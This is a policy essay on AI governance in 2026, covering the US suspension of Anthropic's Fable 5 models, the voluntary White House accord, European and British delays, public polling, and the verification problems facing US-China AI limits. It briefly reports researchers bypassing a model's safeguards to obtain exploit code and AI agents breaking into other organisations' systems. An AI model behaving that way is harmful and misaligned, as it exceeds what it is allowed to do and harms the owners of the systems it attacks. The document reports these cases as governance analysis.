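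Regulators move faster when their authority is clear. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* contrasts Washington with the European Central Bank, which told the largest eurozone banks to show by 31 October how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The ECB needed no new law because it already supervised those banks. But it can only make banks safer from AI models, and has no authority over how anyone builds the models.

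### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, a week after the order, Anthropic released one model in two versions. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, in any country. The restriction covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a copy that Bloomberg had seen.

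According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because Lutnick's order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The government therefore caused the worldwide suspension, although its letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans.

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the letter described in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick did not explain how. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

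Anthropic argued that this was trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. If so, the licence kept foreigners from something they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic chose the tests and had an obvious interest in the result.

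The government's own assessment is harder to examine. At a House committee hearing, a member asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for the assessment, and he gave no details of its findings, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

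The government learned of the weakness from one AI company, which is also a large investor in Anthropic, and another helped it work out how much the weakness mattered. CAISI can test models, but it competes for staff with the companies it tests, and most federal civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year. The first director of the body that became CAISI, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic announced that it had also hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who had helped lead the expert group that advised California's governor on frontier AI. Such moves can spread knowledge in both directions, but companies can always offer more than the government.

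### Was the letter lawful?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence. Kessler testified that such letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

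It is legally unclear whether a model's answer to a user counts as an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is released. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, and that the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can "distil" a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the rules already exempt compiled software, even though engineers can reverse-engineer it with effort. It also points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, while his letter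 covered every foreigner.

In 2025 the administration had abolished the export category that would have given it a stronger legal basis for controlling model weights, though probably not access to a chatbot. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter.

The government backed down before a court had to settle the question. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt reports of serious misuse, and computing power for official testing. The government restricted OpenAI less severely, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's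 advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The episode shows that the US government can stop a frontier model in an afternoon without any new law. It had ruled out compulsory licensing under its own order, but ten days later it imposed a licence under a different power. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau can act against those that ignore the voluntary scheme, which is probably true. But under a rule, every company knows in advance what it must do, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could learn from this letter which flaw would get the next model suspended. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to policy made through private letters, and a Republican, Keith Self, questioned whether the bureau deserved more money for enforcement.

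Politics made the letter even harder to interpret. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. After the suspension, the Pentagon's chief information officer wrote that some things mattered more than "pre-IPO valuation", a reference to Anthropic's planned sale of shares. Officials may have judged the model purely on its risks, but without a published standard, the company's customers and rivals could not check.

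### What the accord binds anyone to do

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and pressure for a response was growing. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign.

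On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order defines the new term exactly as existing law defines the old one, so in official US usage "super intelligence" now covers ordinary software as well as the vastly superhuman systems researchers mean by it.

The accord describes four layers of control. Reuters reported, in an article carried by CNA (2026), that the companies' representatives met officials again on 3 December and agreed dates.

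| Layer | What the accord recommends | What the companies agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
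| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The accord does not legally bind anyone to any of this. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States makes the most precise criticism. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The accord uses "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and work on standards.

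The accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audits. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) complains that no public authority will receive the audits either, and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body since July. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

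The accord's defenders make more modest claims. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a starting point for standards across the industry. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* quotes Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, who sees a balance between regulation and room to innovate, including on safety. It adds that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

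The design has a precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting fraud at Enron. The Act requires listed companies to assess their financial controls, makes most of them hire an outside auditor to check the assessment, and has an independent board committee oversee the auditor. Under that system, a public regulator also inspects the auditors, investors can read the results, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The AI companies have adopted similar internal and external checks without the public oversight or the penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't settle on a single testing method, so two auditors could examine the same model and reach different verdicts.

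The December dates are an improvement because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, though they will learn less about what the auditor was allowed to examine.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It began by commissioning a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That is a wider remit than the June order gave anyone. But the force has no power to make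 rules, so its main use will be to advise Trump and Congress.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 but has had trouble applying it. Duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission publicly refused, but proposed a delay four months later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) lists the new start dates as December 2027 for some of these duties and August 2028 for others. The amendment that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

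The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the law. It also wanted to reduce costs for European firms. Critics thought it had given in to lobbying, and the executives' letter gives them some support, but the standards really were late. European standards bodies depend heavily on experts from industry, so companies supply much of the knowledge needed before the law can start. The Commission left the duties on developers of general-purpose models in place.

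Britain has the opposite problem, with expertise but no law. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. A year later, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that the government had not delivered them. An official update on AI policy in September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, with a single regulator.

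Ministers gave different reasons for the delay over time. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and feared that regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Later they chose to wait for a broader bill that would also cover copyright, an issue that had set the government against musicians and publishers. Adding copyright brought a second source of organised opposition to a bill that would otherwise have had to overcome only a few companies.

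Britain's deeper weakness, according to Ritchie and colleagues, is that it lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's large market. A developer could refuse to serve Britain and lose little. Waiting for others to act therefore makes more sense for Britain than for the United States, where the companies have their staff and headquarters.

### What the public wants

Surveys in the United States consistently find that most people favor caution about AI. Pew Research Center and Gallup are established pollsters, but the Future of Life Institute campaigns against the rapid development of superintelligence, so its result needs more careful interpretation.

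| Survey | Adults | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 | Which worries you more, that the government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
| Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | Keep the rules 80%, go faster 9% |
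| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited, more concerned, or equally both? | More concerned 50%, more excited 10%, both 38% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | Which view of developing superhuman AI is closest to yours? | Not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never, 64%; as fast as possible 5% |

(The questions are paraphrased.)

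Gallup's survey is the most useful of the four because its question included a tradeoff. People often support "rules" in the abstract, and fewer do when rules mean giving something up, yet 80 per cent still chose them. Support was similar among Democrats (88 per cent) and Republicans (79 per cent). But Gallup asked about AI safety together with data security, which many people care about because of fraud and stolen passwords. The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent combines people who want proof first with people who want a permanent ban, and the two groups would vote for different laws. All four surveys predate the break-ins of 2026.

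One reason such majorities seldom become law is that few people choose candidates based on AI policy. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly any mentioned AI. A senator who ignores an 80 per cent majority loses little if those voters care more about prices and immigration, whereas a company that dislikes a bill will remember who supported it. Data centres may make voters care more about AI, because people notice a large building and higher electricity bills. Opposition to them has come from supporters of both parties.

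Congress also gives opponents many chances to block a bill. Suppose a bill must pass a committee and a full vote in each chamber and then get the president's signature. If it has a 70 per cent chance at each of these five stages, its overall chance is about 17 per cent. A company that opposes the bill has to stop it at only one stage, and doesn't need to persuade the public. Supporters also have to agree on a text. Even if they all think "the government should do more", they still have to settle who should test models, what the testers should look for, and who pays when a test is wrong.

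### The case for waiting

Legislators can hold back without being captured by industry or afraid. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and there are good reasons to doubt that an early law would be a good one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when few people outside the industry had used a large language model. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models late in the process. If they had finished a year earlier, the law would not have covered the technology that now matters most.

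Regulatory mistakes can also do harm beyond added paperwork. The suspension of Fable 5 took tools away from people defending networks, including allied ones, and if Anthropic's tests were sound, it gained little security. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms, so a badly designed law could leave the market to the companies people worry about.

Delaying regulation is useful only if the government learns in the meantime. A House of Commons committee concluded in 2016 that AI needed further study before regulation, and British ministers have said much the same since. The UK did eventually build an institute that could test frontier models, and has learned something from it. In the United States, the accord leaves the audit reports with the companies' boards. If the task force wants to know by February whether the controls work, it will have to ask the six companies, which may decline.

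The better argument for restraint therefore supports laws that mainly produce information, such as a duty to report incidents and a right for officials to read the audits. These laws would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be a normal technology, and Congress could repeal them without much harm if they proved useless. They would still have to pass the same five stages as any other bill.

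## Why is it hard for the United States and China to agree on limits?

An American law would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not their Chinese competitors, which opponents often cite as a reason not to pass one. A treaty could bind developers in both countries, but no court has the authority to enforce it against either government. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Yet neither government would gain from an AI system that escaped everyone's control, or from one that helped a terrorist make a pathogen.

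### Why states miss deals that would help both

The political scientist James Fearon asked a similar question about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 in the fighting whoever won. Each can expect 40 from war, so any split that gives both more than 40 is better for both. Fearon argued that rational states may still fight because they have reasons to bluff about their strength, or because one can't trust the other to keep the bargain later, which he called a commitment problem.

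The commitment problem is most severe when power is shifting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and one state's chance of winning a war over it will rise to 80 per cent next year. If that state would lose 10 by fighting, it will then expect 70 from a war and demand at least that much, leaving its rival 30 at most. The rival may prefer to fight now for an expected 40. Both would do better if the rising state could bind itself not to use its new strength, but it can't. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI is in the declining state's position.

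Fear can also drive an arms race between states that have no wish to attack. When one state strengthens its defences, the other can't be sure why and arms too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Scholars call this the security dilemma. AI makes it worse because a data centre that trains a model to repair software looks the same from outside as one that trains a model to break into it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states don't want arms control to deprive them of a technology's civilian uses. A cap on large training runs, for example, would also limit research on new drugs.

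The United States and China can face a security dilemma even if they are not in a race, as long as each government believes the other is racing. Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs* in December, thinks that both governments believe this, and that each wants to become the world's dominant military and economic power. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson 2026) argues that the two countries are not in a race and that one isn't worth running, and Babic and Wong (2026) call the phrase "AI race" a misnomer.

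Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states rarely limit their weapons partly because inspections may reveal too much. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman point out that fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state that means to comply can let the other side inspect. A workable deal has to reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the inspected state, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

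They test this on three arms races. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining doubts contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to accept limits without them. The limits that worked best in that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by its own means. Three cases can't show how often this trade-off decides whether states agree, but they account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

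The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that a coordinated slowdown would fail for lack of trust, because Washington would not accept a freeze it couldn't confirm Beijing was honouring. On Coe and Vaynman's account, good enough monitoring would make trust unnecessary, but it is difficult because of what each side would have to show the other.

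### A worked case

Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a state would gain 10 by secretly breaking an AI agreement and lose 25 if caught. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 40 per cent, since 0.4 × 25 = 10. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 8 to the state under inspection.

| Method | Cheating it detects | Expected penalty | Cost in exposed secrets | Result |
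|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies alone | 25% | 6.25 | 0 | No agreement, because cheating pays |
| Inspectors on site | 50% | 12.5 | 12 | The state refuses, since it would lose 4 overall |
| Remote checks | 45% | 11.25 | 3 | The state accepts and gains 5 overall |

Inspectors would catch the most cheating, but the state would lose 12 by admitting them to protect something worth 8. If the gain from cheating rises from 10 to 12, perhaps because AI has begun to speed up AI research and a small lead is worth more, the chance of detection has to reach 48 per cent to deter cheating. Remote checks then fall short, and the loss from admitting inspectors is still too great, so the agreement fails even though both states want it.

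Coe and Vaynman's own model adds the element of time. One state may try to arm in each period, and the other watches. For a deal that relies only on the watching state's own intelligence, their condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded, and S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war. W − V is what success would be worth to the cheat, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, either because the attempt succeeds and everyone can see the result, or because it fails and the other side notices. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain.

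With S at 10, W − V at 50, k at 1 and no discounting, the deal holds if λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, because the left side is 5.5 and the right side is 4. If λ is 0.3, the right side is 14 and the left side can't exceed 10, so the deal fails even with perfect detection, which would come too late. Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small, which is reasonable for warships that take years to build. If AI came to do most AI research, a few months of hidden work might be enough for a decisive lead, and an agreement would need a way to stop the work as well as detect it.

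### What could outsiders check?

The physical parts of AI development are the best candidates for limits because, like the warships of the 1920s, they are large, expensive and hard to hide.

| What a treaty might limit | What outsiders could observe | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Making and selling AI chips | A few factories make most advanced chips, and sales leave records | Smuggled chips, and those from factories closed to foreigners |
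| Data centres | Satellites show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | What the computers inside are doing |
| Large training runs | Records of the run, which inspectors can partly repeat | Runs on chips that nobody declared |
| Small or widely scattered runs | Very little | Most of them |
| Algorithms | Almost nothing | A better method, which fits in a file or in a researcher's memory |

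Data centres differ from warships in one important way. A shipyard needs years to turn a permitted ship into a forbidden one, whereas a developer can switch a data centre from permitted to forbidden work in minutes. Counting buildings is therefore not enough. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a way to check the work itself in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind model:

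1. States declare their large stocks of AI chips, so that inspectors know how much computing each country can do.
2. During training, the chips save occasional snapshots of the model, and the developer records the data and methods it used.
3. Inspectors choose parts of the run at random and repeat them on chips that both sides trust. Starting from one snapshot, they should arrive at the next.
4. Inspectors add up the declared work to see whether any chips had time for a secret run.

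Inspectors can repeat parts of the training run in a guarded building that the model never leaves, which limits what they learn. They don't need to repeat much of it. If a developer falsified one part in twenty, inspectors who repeated ten random parts would catch it about 40 per cent of the time, and those who repeated twenty would catch it about 64 per cent of the time. All this assumes that the developer declared its chips.

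In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI development. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Because the methods are largely independent, a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If three independent methods each had a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it is 49 per cent. But Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. The Oxford initiative's 2026 research on monitoring computing clusters addresses part of this gap.

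Political distrust extends to the chips that a treaty might rely on. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, over suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied there were any. If a treaty relied on features in American chips, Chinese engineers would need to examine them, and American officials would worry about what China learned about chip design.

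Limits on computing also weaken as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about an eighth as many in two years. A treaty with a fixed limit would gradually stop covering the abilities it was meant to restrain, and lowering the limit to keep up would bring more ordinary data centres under inspection.

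### Proposed institutions

After ChatGPT appeared, many people wanted a single world body for AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for one had faded by March 2024, and many expected overlapping institutions instead. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) had already divided the possible jobs among four institutional models. The problem of inspection affects these models to very different degrees.

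| Model | Job | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate panel | It needs no secret access, but it also does nothing to deter cheating |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance | Bodies for aviation and nuclear energy | Monitoring strong enough to restrain a rival may expose secrets |
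| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Shared systems could have military uses |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers compute and access to models | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Companies and governments may not let foreigners study their best models |

A commission and a safety project could begin without settling the US–China problem. Setting limits would be the governance organisation's job. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to make that job easier, through a body that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country's rules and regulators met an international standard. Members could then refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised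 chips. The scheme covers only civilian AI, which makes it easier to accept but leaves a large gap, because a government could move a forbidden project into a military programme.

Trager's December 2026 article adapts this idea to the break-ins of that summer. He thinks a binding treaty on the pace of AI development is currently unlikely and proposes a standard-setting body that governments could create within months. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which began in 1989 as a short paragraph in a summit declaration. FATF sets standards against money laundering and publishes a blacklist and a grey list of countries that fall short. Banks avoid blacklisted countries because mishandling a risky client can bring fines in the billions. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards.

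An AI version could require countries to make developers accept outside monitoring, and to allow AI to improve itself only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. It would not send international inspectors to companies. Instead, it could read public laws to check, for example, whether the United States required incident reports. It could also use data from the firms that supply computing power, and information that leading developers agreed to share with it directly.

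Checking public laws avoids much of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but a government could break its promise through a secret project without changing the law. FATF's assessors therefore also visit countries and interview officials and bankers to judge whether the rules work in practice. AI assessors would probably have to do the same, and their questions would soon reach matters that governments keep secret.

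FATF's record also gives little guidance on how to deal with great powers. At the end of 2025 its blacklist consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. It suspended Russia's membership after the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist the country. An AI body would need the United States and China to accept its verdicts, and current American law would give it little to certify, since the White House accord is voluntary. Trager expects both countries to join if their trading partners sign, but that depends on whether those partners would withhold trade. His plan is still the most practical of these proposals, because a body that covered most other countries could at least set standards for testing and incident reports while the United States and China decided whether to join.

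### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, proposes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They argue that any state that bids for overwhelming superiority in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then openly attack the project's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb its data centres. If every state expects this, none should try for a monopoly. To keep the threat stable, they recommend that governments explain these steps in advance and build large data centres far from cities.

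In Fearon's commitment problem, a declining state has a reason to strike early. The argument treats this as a deterrent, because the threat of a strike gives the rising state a reason to slow down. For this to work, rivals have to notice a bid for dominance in time and be able to stop it. The state that slows down also has to believe that its rivals will then leave it alone.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's AI projects. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and an intelligence service flags 90 per cent of those bids but also 10 per cent of ordinary projects. Among 200 projects, it would flag 9 of the 10 real bids and 19 of the 190 others. About two warnings in three would be false, and each could lead to an attack on a project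 that threatened nobody. OpenAI missed warnings about its own agents for weeks in 2026, and a foreign service would usually see less than the developer.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than the name suggests, as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued for RAND, a research organisation, in 2025. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, whereas under this scheme it would have to attack a rival that has not attacked anyone. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states can deter each other without perfect intelligence. That is true, but acting on imperfect intelligence is riskier when the response is an air strike than when it is a diplomatic protest.

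The threat of sabotage also makes inspection harder. A visit to a data centre would show a rival where the cooling and power equipment is, which would help it plan an attack. In the worked case, a credible threat of sabotage would raise the cost of inspectors above 12. Governments that want both deterrence and a verified agreement would have to rely on remote checks that reveal nothing useful for an attack.

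### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. These controls have the advantage of not requiring China's consent, though the United States needs help from countries that make chips and chipmaking machines.

The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on AI chips for China. On 9 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the government received 25 per cent of the sales, and critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security, as Babic and Wong recount. In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a large gap in the rules, which had kept Chinese companies from freely buying the best chips but let them rent the chips in other countries. The department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote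 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the controls in this way.

Under the US export rule described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran and other listed countries, and it can apply to chips a data centre already owns if their use changes. Exports of the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, except for those by American companies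 that meet reporting requirements.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls. The new threshold is a little over a third of that number. It applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. Those chips would be enough for many experiments but would be a poor substitute for one large cluster.

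It is hard to measure how well the controls work because outsiders don't know how much Chinese progress depends on smuggled or rented chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than money, which suggests that the controls raised costs. But the controls haven't kept Chinese models far behind, if Anthropic was right that Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China was "probably many years behind" and had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The small number of orders could also mean that China already has enough chips, or that it is accepting slower progress to avoid depending on an American supplier.

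US chip controls give the United States something to offer in exchange for limits in a future agreement. But they also encourage China to build a chip industry outside the foreign supply chain, whose records would be one of the easiest ways to count China's chips. China also has reason to doubt that an offer would last, because Washington barred sales of the H200 chip to China, then allowed them for a fee, and later tightened the rules on rented chips. The tighter rules came out as Trump set off to meet President Xi Jinping, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often makes threats over technology before such meetings.

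### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start new AI safety talks. In that article, former officials defended the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a fair argument in Washington, but it also gives Chinese delegates a reason to say little.

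The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments did not fully agree on terminology. Beijing said it "respects" the American term "super intelligence" but kept calling the technology AI, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

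A channel for reporting AI incidents requires much less of each country than a limit, since each side chooses what to disclose. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle them. No federal law requires American developers to report such incidents to Washington. The two countries could sensibly report cases such as an AI agent breaking into a computer network in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

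The harder problem is getting the other side to believe the message, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also blame a runaway agent. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times article on the talks, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking. The best proof would be the developer's logs of what the agent did and why, but these would also reveal a good deal about the model and how its developer monitors it. Governments could agree in advance on a short extract that would identify an accident without exposing the rest.

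Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but neither government put this in a written statement. In a broader account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

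TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor the military understanding. It is hard to see how anyone could, because a satellite can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer weighed a computer's advice or approved it in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. The temptation to use systems without human control would be greatest during a war, when detection would matter least. The understanding may still help by giving commanders on both sides a reason to refuse such systems in peacetime.

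News coverage in late November described this understanding but no formal session of the new dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. But Vaynman's latest book finds that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leaders, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). If so, the limit McGuire describes could change quickly, which is a reason to develop verification methods before anyone asks for them.

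### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and does roughly the job Ho and colleagues proposed for their commission. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss AI, and the Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a company or issue a binding rule.

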